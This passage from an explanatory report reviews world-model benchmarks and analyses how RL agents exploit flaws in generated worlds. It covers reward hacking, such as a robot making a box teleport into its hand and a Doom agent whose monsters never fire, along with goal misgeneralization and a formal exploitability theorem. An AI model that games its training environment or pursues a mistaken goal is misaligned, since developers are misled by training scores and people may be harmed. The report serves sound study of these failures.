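| WorldPlay (Wan version) | 57.9% | −1.7 | −5.5 | 4.16 | 2.51 |
| LingBot-World | 48.8% | −1.4 | −1.6 | 3.78 | 3.77 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 62.2% | +0.5 | −3.1 | 6.31 | 3.29 |
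| SANA-WM | 65.9% | −2.0 | −3.2 | 5.62 | 4.06 |
| DreamX-World | 56.1% | −1.9 | −1.1 | 5.87 | 5.17 |
| AlayaWorld | 89.6% | −1.6 | −5.6 | 6.53 | 4.41 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 69.5% | −0.6 | −0.9 | 5.92 | 4.24 |
| ABot-World | 65.9% | −3.3 | −3.9 | 5.20 | 3.90 |

Content declined faster than picture quality in nine of the ten models, with DreamX-World as the exception. Matrix-Game 3.0 gained slightly in picture quality while its content score fell three points a minute, so sharp frames can evidently still show broken rooms and misshapen objects.

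No model did best on everything. AlayaWorld had the highest memory score and the fastest decline in content. Matrix-Game 3.0 came second in memory and second to last in evolution. Its result fits the earlier observation that retrieving old frames helps with places that stay the same but not with things that should change, although one model doesn't prove it.

Wang and colleagues tested how well ten models preserve a place when the camera returns to it, and all ten scored higher on texture than on layout. LingBot-World v2, for example, got 6.45 for texture, 5.29 for layout and 5.19 for objects. These scores don't fit their statement that models often keep the coarse layout of a place and lose its fine texture. They also found that the place is often recognizable when the camera goes back the way it came, but that the model frequently generates an entirely different scene when the camera approaches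 from a new direction.

In the evolution test, objects split, merged, duplicated or disappeared, and static objects moved with the camera. Six of the ten models got their lowest mark for whether the actions explained the changes.

Wang and colleagues conclude that newer models keep their picture and content stable for longer, but that memory and evolution remain weak. The claim about memory and evolution is well supported, because even the best model scored only slightly above the midpoint for evolution. The claim about stability rests mainly on the curves of individual rollouts, where older models often collapsed suddenly to scores close to zero and newer ones tended to level off at a usable quality.

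In the averages, progress on memory and evolution is at least as visible as progress on picture quality and content, though from a lower starting point. From the five oldest models to the five newest, the average memory score rose from 4.7 to 5.8 and the evolution score from 3.3 to 4.4. The average decline in content slowed from 3.6 to 2.9 points a minute, but the decline in picture quality sped up from 1.0 to 1.9.

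### How reliable are the scores?

WorldProbe's 180-second limit applies to only one family of goals, and few rollouts came near it. Rollouts averaged between 40 and 60 seconds, depending on the model, and only 8.5% to 26.8% ran for more than a minute. In one extra run without a time limit, DreamX-World ran for 368 seconds and 491 actions. This shows that the agent can keep steering for that long, but one run is not enough to estimate how often a world would last that long.

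The rates of decline rest on even less data, because only 327 rollouts, about a fifth of the total, had complete scores for both picture and content. The decline also may not have been steady, and a rate per minute doesn't show whether it was. For example, a 60-second rollout that scores 8 for 50 seconds and then collapses to 0 has an average of 6.7, and its best-fit line falls by 6.7 points. A rollout that declines evenly from 10 to 3.3 has the same average and the same line. An agent could use the first world for 50 seconds but should probably leave the second much earlier.

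The ratings from the three picture-quality networks also differ. For the Wan version of WorldPlay, one network's rating fell by about 1% of its scale per minute and another's by 45%, which makes the average of the three hard to interpret.

Retries and screening make the results look better than ordinary use would. If a rollout ended before the minimum time, the researchers retried it up to three times and kept the longest attempt. If $p$ is the chance that one attempt lasts long enough, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts does is

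$$1 - (1-p)^3$$

A model with a $p = 0.5$ chance of passing each attempt has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts. If LingBot-World's 48.8% pass rate was measured this way, its chance of passing a single attempt would be 20%. The true chance could be higher, because some failures may come from errors in the tracking program rather than the world model.

The screening then removed rollouts with severe visual faults, which are part of what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Almost 90% of AlayaWorld's rollouts passed, compared with 56% for DreamX-World, which had the best evolution score. If the removed rollouts were the hardest cases, their absence may partly explain DreamX-World's lead.

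The agent chooses its own route, so each model is tested on a different one, which also makes the models harder to compare. The program that prevents collisions keeps the camera away from walls, where DIAMOND's *Counter-Strike* model was least likely to keep the surroundings consistent.

Using a vision-language model as the judge is another weakness. Wang and colleagues gave their agent extra programs because such models reason poorly about space, yet they use the same kind of model to judge geometry and layout. They support the scores with example rollouts that received low marks and show visible damage. In the evolution test, the judge received only about 10 to 14 frames per rollout, or roughly one every four seconds, so it could miss a figure that appears for two seconds.

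When a benchmark estimates the camera's position from the video, a model does not lose memory points for turning 80 degrees when the command was 90. But the estimate relies on recognizing the same features in different frames. If the model has replaced a house and everything around it, the program may place the camera somewhere new. The benchmark would then not compare the two views, and a complete failure of memory would not lower the score. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem in their memory test by comparing the model's output with a recording, and use ViPE only to check whether the model follows actions.

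The memory score also rewards a camera that stays where it is, because the selected frames must be eight seconds apart but the camera does not have to leave in between. LingBot-World v2 came third in memory in WorldProbe, with 5.92, although it does not retain places that have left its context window. It ran with a memory of 18 latents, which cover about 4.5 seconds of video, and six of these were fixed. The fixed latents could have helped when the camera returned to the starting view, and copying the previous frame would have been enough whenever the camera lingered. A score of about 6 is therefore possible without much recall.

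The tested programs also differed slightly from the published ones. Much of the public code requires the entire camera route in advance, and some of it ran out of memory on longer videos. The researchers rewrote it to accept a new action after every chunk. For the first LingBot-World, they used a window of 18 latents because storing the whole history took too much memory. This may partly explain its memory score of 3.78, the lowest of all. They checked that their changes preserved each model's behavior in its original setting, but for most models the longest run with the original code was under ten seconds, so they had no original output to compare the longer rollouts with.

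All ten models are open, so none of these results apply directly to Genie 3 or Genie 4. The benchmarks are also not fully independent, since WorldProbe took some of its starting images from MIND and WorldMark. The published averages have no margins of error, so a difference as small as the one between the memory scores of LingBot-World v2 (5.92) and DreamX-World (5.87) should not count as a ranking.

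### What the tests leave out

An agent that learns a task in a generated world depends on particular facts, such as whether a door is locked or where it put a key. None of these benchmarks measures how long such facts stay consistent. In WorldProbe the agent can only move the camera, and in MIND it can only walk and turn, so neither tests whether a drawer's contents are the same after the agent opens it, leaves the room and comes back.

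A general consistency score is a poor substitute for testing whether the facts a task depends on persist. If a room reappeared without the key the agent needs, the task would be impossible, but the room would still look almost perfect to the judge. A change of wallpaper would lower the texture score without affecting the task. The paired locked-chest cases from the previous section do test such facts, but only for one action at a time and with the facts written into the prompt.

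A more useful test would have the agent change something, look away for a set time, and then look back. Researchers could repeat this with increasingly long absences and report how often the change is still there. Even a high rate might not be enough for a complicated task. If each fact independently had a 90% chance of surviving a one-minute absence, all five facts needed for a task would survive only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$).

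## How could an agent learn to rely on a generator's flaws?

Some flaws in a generated world make a task easier, and an agent that trains there can learn to rely on them. Others make the task harder or impossible, as when a key disappears from a room.

This follows from the way reinforcement learning selects behavior. In one common method, the training program runs the policy several times from the same start and compares the return $G_i$ of each run with the group's average, $\bar{G}$. For every action $a$ that the agent took after observation $o$, it then changes the policy's weights $\theta$ in proportion to

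$$(G_i - \bar{G})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

The second factor is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. Actions from runs with above-average returns therefore become more common, and actions from the other runs become rarer. Since all the returns come from the generated world, an error that raises the return affects the policy in the same way as a skill that does.

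*WoVR* (2026) describes a system that trains robot policies inside a learned video model. Over long rollouts, the model's errors accumulate and produce events that look plausible but are physically wrong, and sometimes false signals of success. Treating such rollouts as accurate during training pushes the policy toward hallucinated outcomes instead of real progress on the task.

The survey *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) points out that a world model's mistakes do more harm the more deeply its feedback affects the agent. If an agent only consults the model before acting, an error may spoil that one decision. Training on the model's feedback changes the agent's weights, so an error also affects later decisions, including those the agent makes without the model.

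An agent can come to depend on a flaw in at least three ways. It can learn to cause the flaw because doing so earns reward, learn to use the flaw as a clue about its situation, or fail to learn a skill that the flawed world does not reward.

### Causing a flaw on purpose

People who play in generated worlds already trigger flaws on purpose. In November 2024, a player of Oasis advised others to look up at the sky to "teleport" if they did not like where they were, according to Know Your Meme's *AI-Generated Minecraft*. An agent could learn this kind of trick by trial and error. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a simulated robot learned a lifting pose that made a box jump into its grasp.

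The following example is invented. An agent meets an enemy in a shooting game and can either take cover or look away and back. Taking cover wins 80% of fights, both in the real game and in a generated copy of it. Looking away wins only 20% of fights in the real game, because the enemy uses the time to aim. In the generated copy, the enemy also vanishes with probability $q$ while it is off screen, and the agent then wins automatically. The agent's chance of winning by looking away is

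$$q + (1-q) \times 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8q$$

This exceeds 80% once $q$ is greater than 0.75. At $q = 0.9$, an agent that switches to looking away raises its win rate in training from 80% to 92%, while its win rate in the real game falls from 80% to 20%. A developer who watched only the training results would not see the decline.

So far, $q$ has been a fixed property of the generator, but the agent would probably have some control over it. Suppose the context window covers three seconds. If the agent looks away for one second, the model will probably draw the enemy again, but after four seconds, no frame in the window shows the enemy. If the agent happened to look away for longer in some fights, it would win more of those fights, and training would make longer looks away more common. The agent could thus learn to look away for longer than the window covers without being told the window's length.

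A longer memory would remove this incentive only if waiting were risky, because otherwise the agent could look away for longer. Suppose every second of looking away carries a 2% risk of getting shot. With a memory of $T$ seconds, the agent's chance of winning is then about $0.92 \times 0.98^T$. Once $T$ reaches 7, this is lower than the 80% chance it has by taking cover.

### Reading a flaw as a cue

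Some flaws occur whatever the agent does, but the agent can still use them as information. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving right, and tested them on 11 new ones. Maps of which parts of the picture influenced the agent's choices highlighted the scoreboard, timer, clouds and background textures. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target reward of 5,000 in training, because the numbers on it rose as the agent advanced through the levels.

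Song and colleagues then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average test score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, while scores typically varied by about 40 between training runs. Relying on the scoreboard had evidently made the agents somewhat worse at new levels.

Sonic's timer is part of the game, but drift could give an agent a similar clock. In the recursion from the section on degradation, the error grows in proportion to the number of steps when $L = 1$, so a network that can estimate the error from the blur or the colors can work out how much time has passed. When $L$ is below 1, the error levels off and can no longer be used to tell the time, so training against drift should also reduce this problem.

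If reinforcements always arrive after 30 seconds, an agent could learn to retreat when the generated picture becomes as blurry as it usually is by that time. In the real game the picture stays sharp, so the agent would behave as if the fight had just begun. This use of drift is conjecture, but agents trained on Sonic have learned to use the timer in the corner of the screen.

An agent may learn such a cue even when a reliable one is available. As a minimal illustration, let the right action be a number $s$, and let the agent see $s$ twice, once as a real feature of the scene and once as an artifact. The agent's action is

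$$a = w_1 s_{\text{real}} + w_2 s_{\text{artifact}}$$

In training, the two inputs are equal, so any weights that add up to 1 give a perfect score. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps, raises them equally until each is one half. In the real environment, the artifact is absent, so its input is zero and the agent's action is only half as large as it should be.

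Song and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of one-step linear control problems. With a limited number of training levels, gradient descent cannot remove the part of the policy that relies on irrelevant features. In their experiments with longer control problems, the gap between training and test results grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. Adding layers to the policy reduced the gap. A video frame contains far more numbers than a list of object positions, so it can contain many more irrelevant features.

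### Skills that never form

In the vanishing-enemy example, the agent also gains little in the generated world from remembering where an enemy was. Suppose remembering raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points whenever the enemy is still there. The agent gets that full gain in the real game, but in the generated copy the enemy is still there in only a fraction $1-q$ of fights. The average gain there is therefore $0.3(1-q)$, or 3 percentage points at $q = 0.9$.

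Detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many fights, given the same amount of chance variation. If searching for the enemy also takes time and lowers the success rate by 5 points, the net effect is negative, and the agent learns not to search. At $q = 1$, training does not reward memory.

The same could happen to a robot learning to pick things up. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *PlayWorld* that world models trained on human demonstrations often show a grasp succeeding when the real one missed. A robot that trains in such a model has less reason to learn to notice a missed grasp and try again.

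A missing skill is harder to detect than a trick. Someone watching recordings of the training would probably wonder why the agent keeps turning its back on enemies. But if the agent never goes back to look for a hidden enemy, its behavior suits the generated world and does not look strange there.

### Why almost every generator misranks some policies

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give a formal account of model exploitation. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the rule by which the real environment changes and $\mathcal{T}'$ the rule of the learned model. $J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ can expect under $\mathcal{T}$. The two rules are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

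$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)$$

In the invented game, $\pi$ takes cover and $\pi'$ looks away. With $q = 0.9$, the two inequalities are $0.8 > 0.2$ and $0.92 > 0.8$, so the pair fits the definition.

The definition concerns only the order of the policies. If a generator raised every policy's win rate by 10 percentage points, its predictions would be wrong, but an agent trained in it would still learn the best policy. A much smaller error can reverse the order of two policies that are nearly equally good.

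Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that exploitable pairs exist in almost every case. The theorem applies to any set of policies that includes at least one policy and all slight variations of its action probabilities. The only exceptions are models that rank all the policies in their true order, and cases where all policies have the same return in one of the two worlds.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose an agent can adjust two probabilities, that of looking away and that of reloading first. Near its current policy, looking away more often changes the return by −0.6 per unit of probability in the real game and by −0.2 in the generated one. Reloading more often changes it by +0.1 per unit in both. The generated game has the right sign on both counts. Now let the agent look away with 0.01 more probability and reload with 0.04 more. The return changes by

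$$0.01 \times (-0.6) + 0.04 \times 0.1 = -0.002$$

in the real game and by

$$0.01 \times (-0.2) + 0.04 \times 0.1 = +0.002$$

in the generated game. The old and new policies are therefore an exploitable pair.

Each world has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the return fastest. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, some change raises the return in one world and lowers it in the other. In a world with finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that, in this case, if the gradients point in the same direction throughout even a small region of policies, the two worlds must rank all policies alike.

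The theorem still applies when the agent is restricted to the set of all policies within a given distance of the best return, or to the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action in each state. Even when an agent has only a finite number of policies to choose from, Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no general guarantee that a useful model without exploitable pairs exists. Earlier work had proved such a guarantee, under mild conditions, for reward functions that imperfectly express what a designer wants.

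### How far ahead can an agent safely plan?

Many exploitable pairs differ too little to matter, as with the gains and losses of 0.002 above. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore define a weaker condition, in which the two worlds must disagree about a pair by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ on both sides. They can rule out such disagreements if the agent does not look too far ahead.

How far an agent looks ahead depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Its effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so $\gamma = 0.99$ gives 100 steps. The model's error $\delta$ is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any outcome of a single step, for any state and action. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no pair of policies exceeds the tolerance as long as the effective horizon is no longer than the safe horizon

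$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The proof starts from an earlier result on how far the returns of a single policy can differ between the two worlds. With an effective horizon of $h$ steps, the difference is at most

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}$$

If one policy beats another by more than $\varepsilon$ in one world and loses to it by more than $\varepsilon$ in the other, the two margins add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Their sum is at most $2B$, so this can't happen when $B \le \varepsilon$. Solving $B = \varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the safe horizon.

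With $\varepsilon = 1$, the largest reward an agent can get in one step, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. The model's error has to fall by a factor of 100 for the agent to look about ten times further ahead. An error of 0.01 gives 11 steps, and 0.0001 gives 101 steps, or about four seconds at 24 steps per second.

A tolerance of one step's reward is strict when the horizon is long, because the agent could earn a total reward of up to 101 over 101 steps. The last column of the table instead uses a tolerance of 10% of the highest possible return, which changes the safe horizon to $1 + 1/(9\delta)$.

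| Largest error per step ($\delta$) | Safe horizon, tolerance of one step's reward | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of the highest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 steps (0.5 seconds) | 12 steps (0.5 seconds) |
| 0.001 | 33 steps (1.4 seconds) | 112 steps (4.7 seconds) |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps (4.2 seconds) | 1,112 steps (46 seconds) |
| 0.00001 | 317 steps (13 seconds) | 11,112 steps (7.7 minutes) |

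These numbers are hard to apply to a real generator because $\delta$ is the largest error anywhere, not the average. DIAMOND's *Counter-Strike* model lets a player jump again in mid-air. Its error for that action is close to 1, so $\delta$ is close to 1 even if the model is perfect everywhere else, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ the safe horizon shrinks to about two steps. Nobody can check every situation in an open world, so $\delta$ is unknown in practice.

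The bound also describes the worst case. Bhamidipaty and colleagues construct a world that attains it, in which the agent earns a reward on every step until it falls into a permanent trap. One action is always safe and the other leads to the trap with probability $\delta$, but the learned model swaps the two. A generator whose errors have little to do with the task would do much better than the bound suggests.

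Bhamidipaty and colleagues' proofs cover worlds with finitely many states, in which the agent can observe the whole state. In an interactive video world model, the picture can omit part of the state, such as an enemy behind the camera. The definition of exploitation still applies because it only compares returns, but the theorem and the safe horizon may not carry over unchanged. The researchers leave this case to future work.

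Even when an exploitable pair exists, training may not find the worse policy. Suppose an agent chooses between taking cover and looking away, and looks away with probability $p$. With the usual way of turning a network's outputs into probabilities, the average push toward looking away is proportional to

$$p(1-p) \times (0.92 - 0.80)$$

This is 0.03 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0012 at $p = 0.01$, about 25 times weaker. An agent that learns to take cover before it tries looking away may therefore need a very long time to discover the trick. Longer training and more exploration, which normally improve an agent, also make this discovery more likely.

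### A failure of skill or of goal?

An agent that relies on a generator's flaw will do badly in the real environment. It may lose the ability to act competently, or it may competently pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, which is called goal misgeneralization.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A conventional program, not a neural network, builds the levels. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and reaching it earned the only reward. For the test, they put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

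A presentation of the work distinguishes this from a failure of capability, such as an agent that can't play properly because its picture has the wrong contrast. The agent that runs past the coin plays well but pursues the wrong goal. Getting the coin and going right had led to the same rewards in training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which goal its developers meant.

The agent might have learned to head for the wall beside which the coin always lay, rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. However, the part of the agent that estimates future rewards gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it and the part that chooses actions had apparently learned different proxies for the coin.

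A score alone would not have settled the question. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent could have scored slightly higher because it was better at staying alive, rather than because it was ever pursuing the coin.

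More varied training largely prevented the failure. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level.

In CoinRun's training levels, unlike in the vanishing enemy example, going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. CoinRun therefore does not meet the strict definition of exploitation, which requires the worse policy to score higher in training. The agent probably learned to go right because that rule is simpler. The same applies to some of the cues discussed earlier. For example, an agent can learn to use drift as a clock even if another clock would work just as well. An agent may therefore learn to rely on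 a flaw that earns it no extra reward, simply because the flaw is easier to learn from.

Langosco and colleagues found other kinds of mistaken goals that a generated world could also produce. In one game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Agents trained with few keys and many chests came to pursue keys for their own sake, and kept collecting them when there were more than they could use. They sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of the keys they already owned, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

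In another game, agents learned to reach a yellow line. When the test offered a yellow gem and a red line, they went for the gem 89% of the time, so they had learned the color more than the shape. If a generator gave every reward object a slight tint, an agent might similarly learn to seek the tint, though this is conjecture.

An agent that has learned to look away from enemies may still be trying to win the fight but expect them to vanish, in which case it lacks a skill. Or it may have learned the wrong goal, which is to keep enemies off the screen. Both agents behave alike in the generated game, and both would lose most of their fights in the real one.

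To distinguish the two goals, researchers would need a situation in which they require different actions. They could, for example, put the agent in the real game with an enemy in front of it and a shot it cannot miss. An agent whose goal is to win should fire if it knows how. An agent whose goal is a clear screen might turn away, shut a door or walk around a corner, and do so competently across many layouts. If the agent merely turned away once, turned back and then moved about aimlessly, a lack of skill would be the better explanation.

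Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for goal misgeneralization, based on whether a policy's behavior is more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for an arbitrary, unoptimized program. They calculated this in a small grid world but acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger ones. Most agents that transfer badly from a generated world will probably never be tested this way, so their failures should not count as goal misgeneralization by default.

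They also explain that the distinction matters because an agent that fails for lack of skill causes accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad results. For example, a robot that expects a box to jump into its hand will probably just drop it, but one that has learned to keep people out of its camera's view might be much more dangerous.

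### When flaws are only noise

Many flaws of generated worlds may do an agent no harm. If a wall changes color or a ghost appears once in a thousand episodes, the agent has nothing to learn from it. The condition for harm becomes clearer if one splits the return in the generated world into two parts:

$$J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi) = J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) + b(\pi)$$

Here $b(\pi)$ is what the flaws add, on average, to the return of policy $\pi$. If $\pi$ is better than $\pi'$ in the real environment, the generated world reverses their order only when

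$$b(\pi') - b(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi')$$

In the vanishing-enemy example with $q = 0.9$, the flaw adds 0.72 to the chance of winning by looking away and nothing to the chance of winning by taking cover. This is more than taking cover's real advantage of 0.6, so looking away appears better. If an intruder instead ended 10% of fights at random, and the agent lost those fights whatever it did, taking cover would still be better, winning 72% of fights compared with 18% for looking away.

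Random flaws can still mislead training for a while. If a flaw gives the agent a win in 10% of fights, chance makes its success rate vary by about three percentage points over 100 fights, but only 0.3 points over 10,000. More training therefore averages out random flaws, but makes a flaw that consistently favors one policy easier to detect and learn.

Training with noise may even make a policy more robust. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) describes an early experiment that evolved robot controllers in simulation. The researchers added noise to the simulated sensors and found that too much was better than too little, because it encouraged more general solutions. An agent trained in a generated world that sometimes changes without warning could similarly learn to check again before it acts.

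But this benefit has a limit. According to the same survey, another experiment showed that unreasonably high noise can produce controllers that rely on the noise. For example, random jolts might free a robot from every corner it gets stuck in, so it never has to learn to turn around.

Noise can also weaken long-term planning. Suppose that at every step, the generator has a probability $\alpha$ of replacing the scene with a random one, whatever the agent does. The agent's preparations then survive each step with probability $1-\alpha$. The best policy in this world is the same as the best policy in the real environment with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-\alpha)$ instead of $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50. The agent can't learn to exploit this flaw, but it has less reason to remember things or prepare for later steps.

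The noise argument is also limited, because a flaw is harmless noise only if its probability and its effect on the reward don't depend on what the agent does, and it tells the agent nothing useful about its situation. In the vanishing-enemy example, the agent cannot predict whether a particular enemy will vanish, and the same scene may turn out differently the next time. But enemies vanish much more often after the agent looks away, and that average difference is enough for the agent to learn from.

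Real flaws often don't meet this condition. Hansen and Wang found that hallucinations concentrate where training data are scarce, and an agent can choose to go to such places. If it happens to earn more reward there, training will teach it to return.

Some generators also err more often in the agent's favor than against it. Yin and colleagues compared a world model trained on six hours of human demonstrations, which mostly showed successful attempts, with one trained on six hours of a robot's unsupervised play, which included many misses, slips and collisions. They tested both on more than 500 clips from over 20 robot policies and measured how different the generated frames looked from the real ones (lower is better). The two models scored almost the same on successful attempts, 0.084 and 0.082, but on missed grasps the model trained on demonstrations scored 0.080 and the model trained on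 play scored 0.066.

Yin and colleagues explain that models trained on narrower data often predict whatever those data mostly contain, which would account for the false successes. Developers who want to teach a model how a task works will naturally record people doing it well, so a bias toward success may be common.

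## Have agents been found using the flaws of learned worlds?

Researchers have found agents using the flaws of a learned world in at least four projects. In each, the flaw was a false rule about the result of an action, such as that a box jumps into an open hand. Nobody seems to have shown an agent using drift or forgetting in a long rollout. Other agents have trained entirely inside learned worlds and then done well outside them, so agents do not always learn to rely on the flaws of the world they train in.

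### The monsters that never fired

The best-known case comes from *World Models* (2018), the paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that popularized the term "world model". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells it under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". *World Models* uses Take Cover, a *Doom* scenario in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the agent has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 steps over 100 rollouts.

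Ha and Schmidhuber trained their agent on latents, without generating any pictures. An autoencoder compresses each frame to a latent of 64 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, then predicts the next latent and whether the agent dies. They trained both networks on 10,000 rollouts of an agent that acted at random. They then used this model to train a small controller with 1,088 weights, in rollouts of up to 2,100 steps, and tested the controller in the real game.

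In early experiments, the controller found two tricks that don't work in *Doom* itself. In some rollouts, it moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing a single shot. It could also extinguish fireballs as they began to form by moving in a certain way.

The controller had unusually good access to the model. It received both the latents of the current frame and the recurrent network's memory, which the network uses to predict whether a monster will fire. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the internal memory of a game engine. The training data also probably contained little of what happens when an agent dodges for half a minute, because the recordings came from an agent that acted at random, and such an agent survives for about 210 steps, or six seconds.

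To make such tricks harder, Ha and Schmidhuber made the model more random. Their recurrent network predicts a mixture of possible futures, such as one in which a monster fires and one in which it holds back. A setting called temperature, written $\tau$, controls how often the program picks the less likely ones. In the usual form of the technique, if an event has probability $p$ and there is only one alternative, the program picks the event with probability

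$$p_\tau = \frac{p^{1/\tau}}{p^{1/\tau} + (1-p)^{1/\tau}}$$

For example, if the network gives a monster a 10% chance of firing, the monster fires 13% of the time at $\tau = 1.15$ and 1.2% of the time at $\tau = 0.5$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the chance is less than one in a billion.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller at five temperatures and tested each version in 100 rollouts of the real game. The ± values appear to be standard deviations across rollouts.

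| Temperature in training | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent survived for nearly the whole minute in the model but for less than six seconds in the real game. The gap is widest at a temperature of 0.10, where the monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. Almost any policy gets a perfect score there, so the agent never learns to dodge. As in the vanishing-enemy example, the agent fails to learn a skill rather than causing a flaw on purpose. Ha and Schmidhuber give no separate score for the controller that put out fireballs.

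They also write that the agent trained at 0.10 did worse than a random one. The difference is 17 steps, about 1.4 times its standard error, so the table shows only that the agent was no better than random.

The same table contains an early success, the agent trained at 1.15. It lasted longer in the real game than in the model, and its 1,092 steps beat the best published score at the time, 820. It had learned to dodge fireballs that were more erratic than those in the real game. The model could not keep track of how many monsters there were, but this evidently did the agent little harm.

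### A box that comes to the hand

A more recent case, with a world model that generates video, is the robot that learned to make a box jump into its grasp. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. Their world model has 1.4 billion parameters and generates ten frames per second at 256 by 256 pixels. Each episode starts with 32 recorded frames and continues with 64 generated ones, so the agent acts for 6.4 seconds.

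The policy learned from scratch, without imitating human demonstrations. Its reward came from a small network that classifies whether each frame looks like part of a demonstration of the task. Such a network gives a reward when a box is in the hand, regardless of how the box got there.

Reinforcement learning soon produced two exploits. In one, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into the hand. In the other, the hand stayed some distance away and pulled the box closer with what the researchers call an "invisible force".

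Amigo and colleagues then ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and recorded how the box actually moved. They added these recordings to the original 16.5 hours of training data, fine-tuned the world model, and trained a new reward network. They did this seven times and collected 4.4 hours of recordings in all. In their before-and-after examples, the box no longer teleports or slides toward the hand.

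After the repairs, a policy trained in the model lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy that imitated 231 human demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 10, and the difference is too small to show which policy is better. Amigo and colleagues do not report how the exploiting policies scored in the model or on the robot, so it is unclear how much the repairs improved the success rate. The repairs took seven rounds, which suggests that fixing one exploit did not remove the rest.

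They also trained a policy in the same model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it succeeded only once in 10 attempts. The success rate alone does not show whether PPO found an exploit that the repairs had missed or simply learned less.

Some shortcuts exploit the reward rather than the generator's flaws. In another of their tasks, a robot dog had to push a cube into a soccer goal. It could earn a reward of 1 for a frame that resembled a demonstration and 10 for a frame with the cube in the goal. With 64-step episodes, PPO learned to repeatedly approach the cube and back away, collecting rewards of 1. This would work just as well in a perfect simulator.

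### Grasps that miss and still succeed

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, found a similar flaw in a planning system. Before acting, a planner drafts a sequence of actions, uses a world model to predict where it leads, and revises the draft. Their planner, RP1, is a neural network that learned to revise plans by practicing inside the world model. They tested it on 25-step plans with two world models, LeWorldModel and PLDM, which predict only latents.

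In one task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube and carry it to a goal. Sommer and Schilling examined the failed attempts with LeWorldModel and found that the model predicted the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. Better planning cannot solve this problem, because the model already predicts that a plan with a missed grasp will succeed.

They therefore corrected the world model. In each round, they ran the trained planner in the simulator and recorded 3,600 attempts. They then fine-tuned the world model on a mix of these attempts and the original training data, and retrained the planner. The adjusted scores in the table account for the 56% of tasks that count as successes even if the arm does nothing. If $s$ is the success rate in percent, the adjusted score is $100\,(s-56)/(100-56)$.

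| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted before | Adjusted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6 | 84.8 |

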